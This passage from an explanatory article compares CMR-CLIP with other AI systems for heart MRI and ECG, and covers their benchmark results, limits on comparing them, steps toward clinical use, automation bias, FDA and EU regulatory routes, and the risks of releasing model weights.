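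Shad and colleagues cite an ejection fraction error of 2.95 points for a UK Biobank model that combines hidden-image training with contrastive training. The description fits ViTa. This is the lowest error among the systems compared here, but again it was measured on scans from the same database as the training scans.

An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signals through electrodes on the skin, can also replace the report in training. The model then learns to match each person's ECG with their heart scan, as CMR-CLIP learns to match scans with reports.

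Pairing the two tests is useful because they contain partly different information. An ECG shows rhythm problems and delays in the electrical signal, and can show signs of an old heart attack, but it can't show exactly where a scar lies or how much blood a ventricle holds. For the man on the stairs, the combination could help show whether he has amyloidosis. A thick heart wall usually produces strong electrical signals, but in amyloidosis they are often weak because the extra thickness isn't muscle. This training may help hospitals more with ECGs than with MRI, because a model that had learned from MRI could use an ECG, a much cheaper test, to pick out patients who need a scan.

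### Questions about anatomy

Matching whole exams with whole reports doesn't teach a model which parts of the images to focus on. CARA-VL, which Guo and colleagues introduced in September 2026, addresses this with questions about anatomy. It is a language model that can process images, and they trained it in two stages.

Training began with 128,915 questions about what the images show and where, such as which side of the left ventricle the right ventricle is on. The answers came from outlines that experts had drawn. The next 42,799 questions covered 14 clinical tasks, with answers calculated from outlines and other measurements. For example, a wall at least 13 millimeters thick counted as thickened. None of the training images needed a report, but experts still had to draw the outlines or check the ones that software drew.

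CARA-VL also directs its attention to the part of the heart that a question concerns. It divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and estimates how much of each cell contains heart muscle, left ventricle or right ventricle. A question about wall thickness raises the attention scores of cells with muscle, and a question about the size of the left ventricle raises the scores of cells inside it. At the start of training, the largest boost is 2 points, which gives a cell about 7.4 (e²) times the weight of an equally relevant cell outside the region. The model then learns how strong the boost should be for each task.

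Guo and colleagues tested CMR-CLIP and the Penn system on the same scans. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 50%:

| Test | CARA-VL | CMR-CLIP | Penn system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, average of six questions | **90.7%** | 68.1% | 47.1% |
| Private cohort, answers from measurements | **79.5%** | 67.5% | 48.2% |
| Private cohort, answers from doctors' reports | 66.1% | **66.5%** | 47.9% |
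| Is there a scar on this LGE image? | **82.9%** | 63.1% | 50.3% |
| Does the left ventricle pump weakly (long-axis films)? | **78.1%** | 70.0% | 53.0% |

CARA-VL's large lead on ACDC disappeared on the private cohort when the correct answers came from doctors' reports. Those answers often contradicted the ones based on measurement rules. The left ventricle counted as enlarged in 12.3% of cases by the rules and 58.4% by the reports, which used lower cutoffs borrowed from heart ultrasound. A model can therefore score much better or worse depending on whether it was trained and tested by the same standard.

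CARA-VL also had the advantage of training on the same 14 tasks and on data from other patients in the ACDC dataset. A version without the anatomy questions or the attention mechanism still scored 86.2% on ACDC, so these two features account for only 4.5 points of its 22.6-point lead over CMR-CLIP.

CMR-CLIP was designed for 64 frames but got only the one or two images that accompanied each question. Guo and colleagues also don't explain how they got answers from CMR-CLIP and the Penn system, neither of which answers questions on its own. The Penn system scored 42.9% on hypertrophy here, worse than guessing, despite an AUC of 0.910 for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in its developers' tests. Its scores probably reflect the setup more than its ability to read scans.

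### Software that calls a measuring tool

CineMR, from October 2026, relies on other software for measurements. Li and colleagues gave a general-purpose model six tools, including one that outlines the ventricles, adapted from CineMA, and one that calculates their volumes. For the man on the stairs, the model would request outlines and pass them to the volume tool, which would return volumes of 120 and 54 milliliters and an ejection fraction of 55%. The model would then compare the ejection fraction with a written rule.

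The model first learned from worked examples of tool use. It then practiced on its own, earning a reward for each correct answer and a bonus if it had also used the right tools. Afterward, it chose exactly the right set of tools for 99.8% of the questions that required them.

Choosing the right tools wasn't enough for CineMR to answer most of the test questions correctly, and it got 35.9% right on the first try. It did best on yes-or-no questions, at 65.3%, but got only 10.8% of the numbers right and 13.3% of the full diagnoses, which required choosing among ten categories.

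Li and colleagues say the tools improved the accuracy of ventricular measurements by 20.4–23.7%, apparently meaning percentage points. On questions about volumes and ejection fraction, the tool's own result was correct 28–34% of the time, compared with 4–11% for the model's final answers. The reported gain is the difference between the tool's accuracy and the model's, so users would get it only by reading the tool's output themselves. The gap exists partly because the model often failed to pass on a correct measurement.

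The tools also made less difference to the overall score than the gain suggests. CineMR still got 34.8% of the questions right without the three tools that produce measurements, and 27.9% without any tools.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

These are the main systems side by side:

| System | Learns from | Data | Main result | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR-CLIP | Cine and LGE images with report impressions | 13,786 studies, up to 11,028 for training | Average zero-shot AUC of 0.764 for seven findings | Weights, MIT license |
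| Penn system (Shad and colleagues) | Cine films with sentences from whole reports | 14,073 scans, 9,427 for training | AUC of 0.921 for amyloidosis after labeled training | Weights, free for academic use |
| EchoCLIP | Ultrasound images with reports | 224,685 studies, 195,082 for training | Ejection fraction error of 7.1 points at an outside hospital | Code and weights |
| CineMA | Cine images alone | About 15 million images from 74,916 studies | Ejection fraction error of 3.34 points | Li and colleagues adapted it for CineMR |
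| CARA-VL | Questions about anatomy and findings | 171,714 questions | 90.7% balanced accuracy on ACDC | Developers plan to release questions based on public scans |
| CineMR | Questions, with measuring tools | 11,531 questions, 7,020 for training | 35.9% correct on the first try | Code, questions and weights |

The results come from different patients, tasks and scoring methods, so the table can't show which system is best. An AUC of 0.921, a balanced accuracy of 90.7% and an error in percentage points can't be compared directly. Guo and colleagues' test is the exception, but it has the problems described above.

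CMR-CLIP, CARA-VL and CineMR were all tested on the ACDC dataset, but their scores may not be comparable because the tests differed. CMR-CLIP's developers tested it on sorting 40 patients into disease groups, Guo and colleagues asked about individual images from 50 patients, and Li and colleagues used 696 questions that included numbers and diagnoses.

ACDC also lacks LGE images, and none of the public datasets that Guo and colleagues collected includes written reports. A fair benchmark for all these systems would need complete exams, reports, measurements and confirmed diagnoses from the same patients.

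Shad and colleagues run a public leaderboard and offer to test other teams' models on their data. makiyeah has released CMR-CLIP's weights under a license that allows almost any use, so anyone, including its developers, could submit it. But the leaderboard's scans are cine films, so the test would cover only part of what CMR-CLIP can do.

According to the *Peer Review File*, the editor and a referee both asked for comparisons with specialized models. The team added VideoMAE-CLIP and the amyloidosis model, but each was built by the team or its hospital, so the comparisons don't show how CMR-CLIP would do against an outside team's best system. The Penn system would have been an obvious choice for that test.

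### What each can do that the others can't

CMR-CLIP is the only system in the table that combines moving images and LGE images from an exam in one embedding. This matters for diagnoses that draw on both, such as amyloidosis. CARA-VL can also process both types, but it answers one question at a time about one or two images.

CMR-CLIP is also the only MRI system in this comparison with published results for searching an archive in both directions, using a scan to find reports or a report to find scans. EchoCLIP does the same for ultrasound. The Penn system's design should allow this too, but Shad and colleagues concentrated on diagnosis and ejection fraction.

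CMR-CLIP can score a scan for "left ventricle is dilated", but it doesn't measure the ventricle's volume, the thickness of the wall or the amount of scar. CineMA and CineMR's tools can outline the ventricles, and software can calculate volumes from those outlines. CARA-VL can name the segments of the wall that are too thick, though it often gets them wrong.

A doctor can also use measurements to check an answer. In the *Peer Review File* for the Penn system, a referee asked how a physician could reassess a result that came without volumes, wall thickness or muscle mass. The question applies even more to CMR-CLIP, which doesn't estimate the ejection fraction either. If it gave the man on the stairs a high score for hypertrophy, his doctor would still have to measure the wall, or use other software to do it, before relying on the score.

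## What would have to happen before hospitals could use it?

CMR-CLIP is a research model, and its developers say it isn't ready for clinical use, according to Cleveland Clinic. Kwon told Narang in July 2026 that all testing so far had used past cases. The comparison that Guo and colleagues published in September appears to be the only later evaluation, and it also used existing scans. Guo and colleagues concluded that even their own system, which scored higher, wasn't good enough for clinical use. The Cleveland Clinic announcement lists plans for further research but no clinical trial, product or application to regulators.

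### Scans and patients the model hasn't learned from

The team plans to add perfusion images, T2-weighted images and parametric maps. T2-weighted images make swollen tissue look bright, which helps doctors recognize inflammation. Parametric maps give each point in the muscle a measured value, so they can reveal disease that has spread evenly through the wall. LGE can miss such disease because it relies on contrast between healthy and diseased areas.

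The model has little room for other types of scan because it takes only 64 frames per exam. For the man who gets short of breath on the stairs, those are about 36 cine and 28 LGE frames. A perfusion scan of three slices over 40 heartbeats would add 120 frames to his exam. If the model sampled evenly from all the frames, it would then use only about 17 cine and 13 LGE frames. Doubling the input to 128 frames would nearly restore the original cine and LGE counts, but each block of the video encoder would have to make about 2.5 times as many comparisons (calculated).

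To find out whether the new images help, the team could train versions of the model with and without each type of image and test them on the same patients. *CardioLens* has a suitable way to score the reports, using a separate checklist for each type of scan. The checklists cover whether the report mentions an abnormality, where it is and what it looks like.

Incomplete exams, which the team excluded, are a more immediate problem. The team could test the existing model on them to see how much its accuracy drops. If the drop is large, they could retrain the model with some series randomly hidden, so that it learns to work when series are missing.

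A new hospital would also have to sort its images correctly before the model could use them. CMR-CLIP's developers sorted theirs using the scanner's descriptions, which vary between hospitals. Software can also recognize image types, and *BAAI Cardiac Agent* reports 98.0% accuracy at this. But CMR-CLIP needs six series from each exam. If the software identified each one correctly 98% of the time and its errors were independent, about 11% of exams would contain at least one mistake.

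The training data also centered on diseases of the left ventricle. Cleveland Clinic says the system needs more varied diagnoses and patients. Standard measurements often can't distinguish rare diseases. The developers argued in the *Peer Review File* that doctors most need help with these, such as Fabry disease, an inherited disorder that can thicken the heart wall, but the published disease tests don't include Fabry disease. One hospital sees few such patients, so a convincing test would have to pool confirmed cases from several centers.

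The results also don't show whether the model works equally well across demographic groups. When a referee asked about demographic bias, Nakashima and colleagues added a table describing their patients, but they broke down the supplementary results only by scanner manufacturer and magnet strength, not by sex, age or ethnicity. Women account for 44% of the studies. Their hearts are usually smaller, so a wall that is too thick for a woman might look normal to a model that has learned more from men. The team knows each patient's sex, so it could easily compare the scores for men and women without collecting new scans.

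The training data is also aging. Cleveland Clinic has given both 2022 and 2023 as its final year, and the developers told the referees it was 2023. Scanning has changed since then. GE HealthCare, for example, offers AI software that records a cine film of each slice in a single heartbeat, and these films may look different from the ones CMR-CLIP trained on. Testing the model on scans from each year since 2023 would show whether its performance is declining.

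### Testing it in a working clinic

A cautious first step would be a silent trial, in which CMR-CLIP processes every new scan but no doctor sees the results. This would show how often an exam lacks the right images and how long processing takes. It would also let the hospital set its own cutoffs between "yes" and "no", which matters because accuracy fell sharply on some findings in Florida even where the model still ranked patients well.

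The silent trial could also repeat the comparison with doctors on more patients, since the model's small lead could have been due to chance. If the true difference is as large as in the earlier test, a study would need roughly 700 patients to have an 80% chance of confirming it (calculated). That is nearly three times as many as the earlier test included, so several hospitals would probably have to take part.

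Even a clear win wouldn't show that patients benefit. Tavakoli and colleagues criticized an earlier heart MRI model because nobody had tested whether it made doctors more accurate or faster, reduced disagreement between them or changed treatment. Nobody has published a test like that for CMR-CLIP either. Such a test would require doctors to read new scans with and without the system, preferably with the exams assigned at random.

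They also pointed out that doctors interpret a heart scan alongside the patient's symptoms, blood tests, electrocardiogram and earlier scans. CMR-CLIP uses only the images, although its report-writing model, CMR-TARGET, also uses the doctor's reason for ordering the exam. If the man on the stairs had an earlier scan showing a thinner wall, a doctor would want to know how quickly it had thickened, but CMR-CLIP has no built-in way to compare the two scans.

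### A draft for the doctor to edit

Kwon wants to validate the system and then start using it for clinical reporting. She told Narang that the long-term goal is to automate both scanning and reporting, with a physician still checking every report. She said that even a rough draft that a doctor could correct would save time and might improve quality.

The time a draft saves depends on what it contains. CMR-TARGET writes only the impression, so the doctor must still measure the heart and look through the images. If writing the impression took 5 of the 40 minutes that Cleveland Clinic quotes for a reading, a perfect draft could save at most an eighth of the time. The developers told the referees that commercial measuring tools, combined with well-designed data systems, can already cut documentation time drastically. A more useful draft might include the heart measurements, as the complete reports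 in *BAAI Cardiac Agent* do.

Companies that make AI drafting tools for other scans report that the tools save time. The radiology company Harrison.ai reported in its release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that showing radiologists an AI draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported an 18% gain in efficiency for Cognita's chest X-ray tool, based on preliminary data. These are early results for products the companies hope to sell, and a heart MRI exam has far more images to check than a chest X-ray.

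Harrison.ai also found that, on average across 14 types of important finding, its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that radiologists had missed when working alone. That suggests drafts can catch mistakes as well as save typing. But the figure doesn't show how many false findings the drafts added, or whether radiologists would accept the correct ones.

The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without checking it properly. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has warned that doctors may rely too much on software, especially when time is short. A speaker quoted in a press report, reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), considered AI drafts inevitable but worried about radiologists "just accepting some mediocre AI generated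 report".

These warnings don't measure how often doctors accept wrong drafts. Following the computer isn't always a mistake, as the heart ultrasound trial showed. The outcome depends on how good the advice is and whether doctors can recognize when it's wrong.

It would be risky to accept CMR-TARGET's drafts unchecked, because they fail to mention most enlarged right ventricles and nobody has measured how often they include findings that aren't in the scan. Omissions may be especially easy to miss, because the draft contains nothing about them for the doctor to question.

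Researchers could test this by planting known errors in some drafts and having doctors edit them. For the man on the stairs, one draft might name hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and leave out the suspicion of amyloidosis. They would count how many doctors restored it and still recommended the nuclear scan, then compare the results with those of doctors who had no draft. They should record reading time in the same study, since a tool could save time because doctors check less.

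### What regulators would require

Having a doctor review every draft wouldn't exempt CMR-CLIP from US regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports medical decisions, and the FDA updated its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The American College of Radiology also says that any function that analyzes images to generate diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight. Some software that works only from the text of medical records can still qualify for the exemption.

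In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said he didn't expect the updated guidance to have much effect on traditional radiology AI.

The evidence a developer needs depends on what the software is for. The developer of a measuring tool mainly has to show that its measurements are right. The FDA has cleared one such tool, Heartvue.Proton, which displays, processes and measures heart MRI scans, according to Barbella's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform*. The clearance came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route can be quick. The FDA took three months to clear Lower Limb AI, an image-processing tool, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

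GE HealthCare also has clearance for AI that speeds up MRI scanning, including scans of the heart. Neither that software nor Heartvue.Proton is described as diagnosing disease. CMR-CLIP would differ from both because its main use would be to suggest a diagnosis, and it doesn't measure the heart. Its developer would need evidence that the suggestions are correct and that doctors can use them safely.

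The 510(k) route can cover diagnostic software too. Qure.ai's qCT Lung, which detects lung nodules and describes features that help doctors assess them, received clearance for 10 findings in one decision, according to the company's *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). If no earlier device were similar enough to CMR-CLIP, its developer would probably need the De Novo route, meant for new types of low- and moderate-risk devices. Few AI devices have used that route. Of the 1,430 on the FDA's list through 2025, 1,376 used 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

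A model with many possible uses doesn't get one general permission for all of them. Aidoc built its chest X-ray drafting tool on the same underlying architecture as its FDA-cleared triage software for abdominal CT scans, but the drafting tool is going through FDA review separately, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*. Getting permission for CMR-CLIP would be harder because users can search for anything they can describe in words, and no company could test every possible description. A first product would more likely have a fixed list of findings with fixed wording, each tested separately.

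Updates need planning too. Cleveland Clinic says CMR-CLIP will need continuous learning to stay relevant, but an update could make it worse at some tasks. The FDA lets companies get a plan for specified changes approved in advance, including the tests each new version must pass. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 12 records mentioning such plans among the 86 AI devices authorized that quarter. A plan might cover retraining CMR-CLIP on newer scans of the same types. Adding perfusion images or new diseases would be a bigger change and might need another application.

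Several drafting tools, including those from Harrison.ai, Aidoc and Cognita, have the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with the agency during development but doesn't allow it to sell the product. Harrison.ai says only 16% of devices with the designation have received marketing authorization.

In the European Union, an independent organization called a notified body checks higher-risk medical devices before sale. One has certified a2z-Drafter, which detects 182 findings on CT scans and helps draft reports. The tool is a Class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI, says that each finding had to meet criteria set in advance and that the radiologist must still review the whole scan. A broad drafting tool can therefore reach the European market, but a2z-Drafter has no FDA clearance. CMR-CLIP would need its own assessment in each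 market.

| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Heartvue.Proton | Measures heart MRI scans | FDA-cleared |
| Sonic DL for 2D (GE HealthCare) | Speeds up MRI scanning, including of the heart | FDA-cleared |
| qCT Lung | Detects and describes lung nodules on CT | FDA-cleared |
| a2z-Drafter | Detects findings and helps draft CT reports | EU-certified, not FDA-cleared |
| Harrison.ai's drafting tool | Drafts radiology reports | FDA breakthrough designation, not cleared |
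| CMR-CLIP | Matches heart MRI scans with text | Research model |

### What outsiders can check

The team first released only CMR-CLIP's code. A referee pointed out that the weights were missing and called them the most important part, so the team published those too. The weights are available from makiyeah under the permissive MIT license, but the license doesn't affect whether a hospital may use the model for patient care.

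The download contains the video and text encoders and the layers that produce the embeddings. CMR-TARGET and the classifiers behind the disease accuracies aren't listed. Outsiders can therefore run CMR-CLIP on their own scans, but they would have to train new classifiers to test its diagnoses and build another report writer to test its draft reports. They also can't repeat the main tests, because Cleveland Clinic's scans and reports aren't public.

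This also limits the search function. Kwon suggested that doctors could use a library of past cases for training and for comparing rare diagnoses. A small hospital could download the model but not the library, and its own archive might contain few examples of the diseases its doctors find hardest to recognize. Either Cleveland Clinic would have to offer access to its cases, or several hospitals would have to build a shared collection.

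Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing the data. Cleveland Clinic's ethics board waived patient consent, and the team removed identifying details from the scans and reports. But the software that searched the reports could have missed an unusual name, and a rare combination of diseases might identify someone even without a name.

Publishing the weights carries a smaller risk. The model trained on the same pairs of scans and reports 100 times and may have memorized some. Someone who already had a patient's scan and report might be able to tell that the patient was in the training data if the model matched the two unusually closely. The team's check for copied reports didn't test whether CMR-TARGET repeats sentences from its training reports or whether the weights reveal who was in the data. The team could test both with the records it already has.

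Hospitals could test the model independently without sharing patient data. Each could run the public weights on its own computers, using the same list of findings and scoring rules, and publish only the results. Hospitals with GE, Canon or United Imaging scanners would be the best place to start, since the developers' tests didn't cover those machines.
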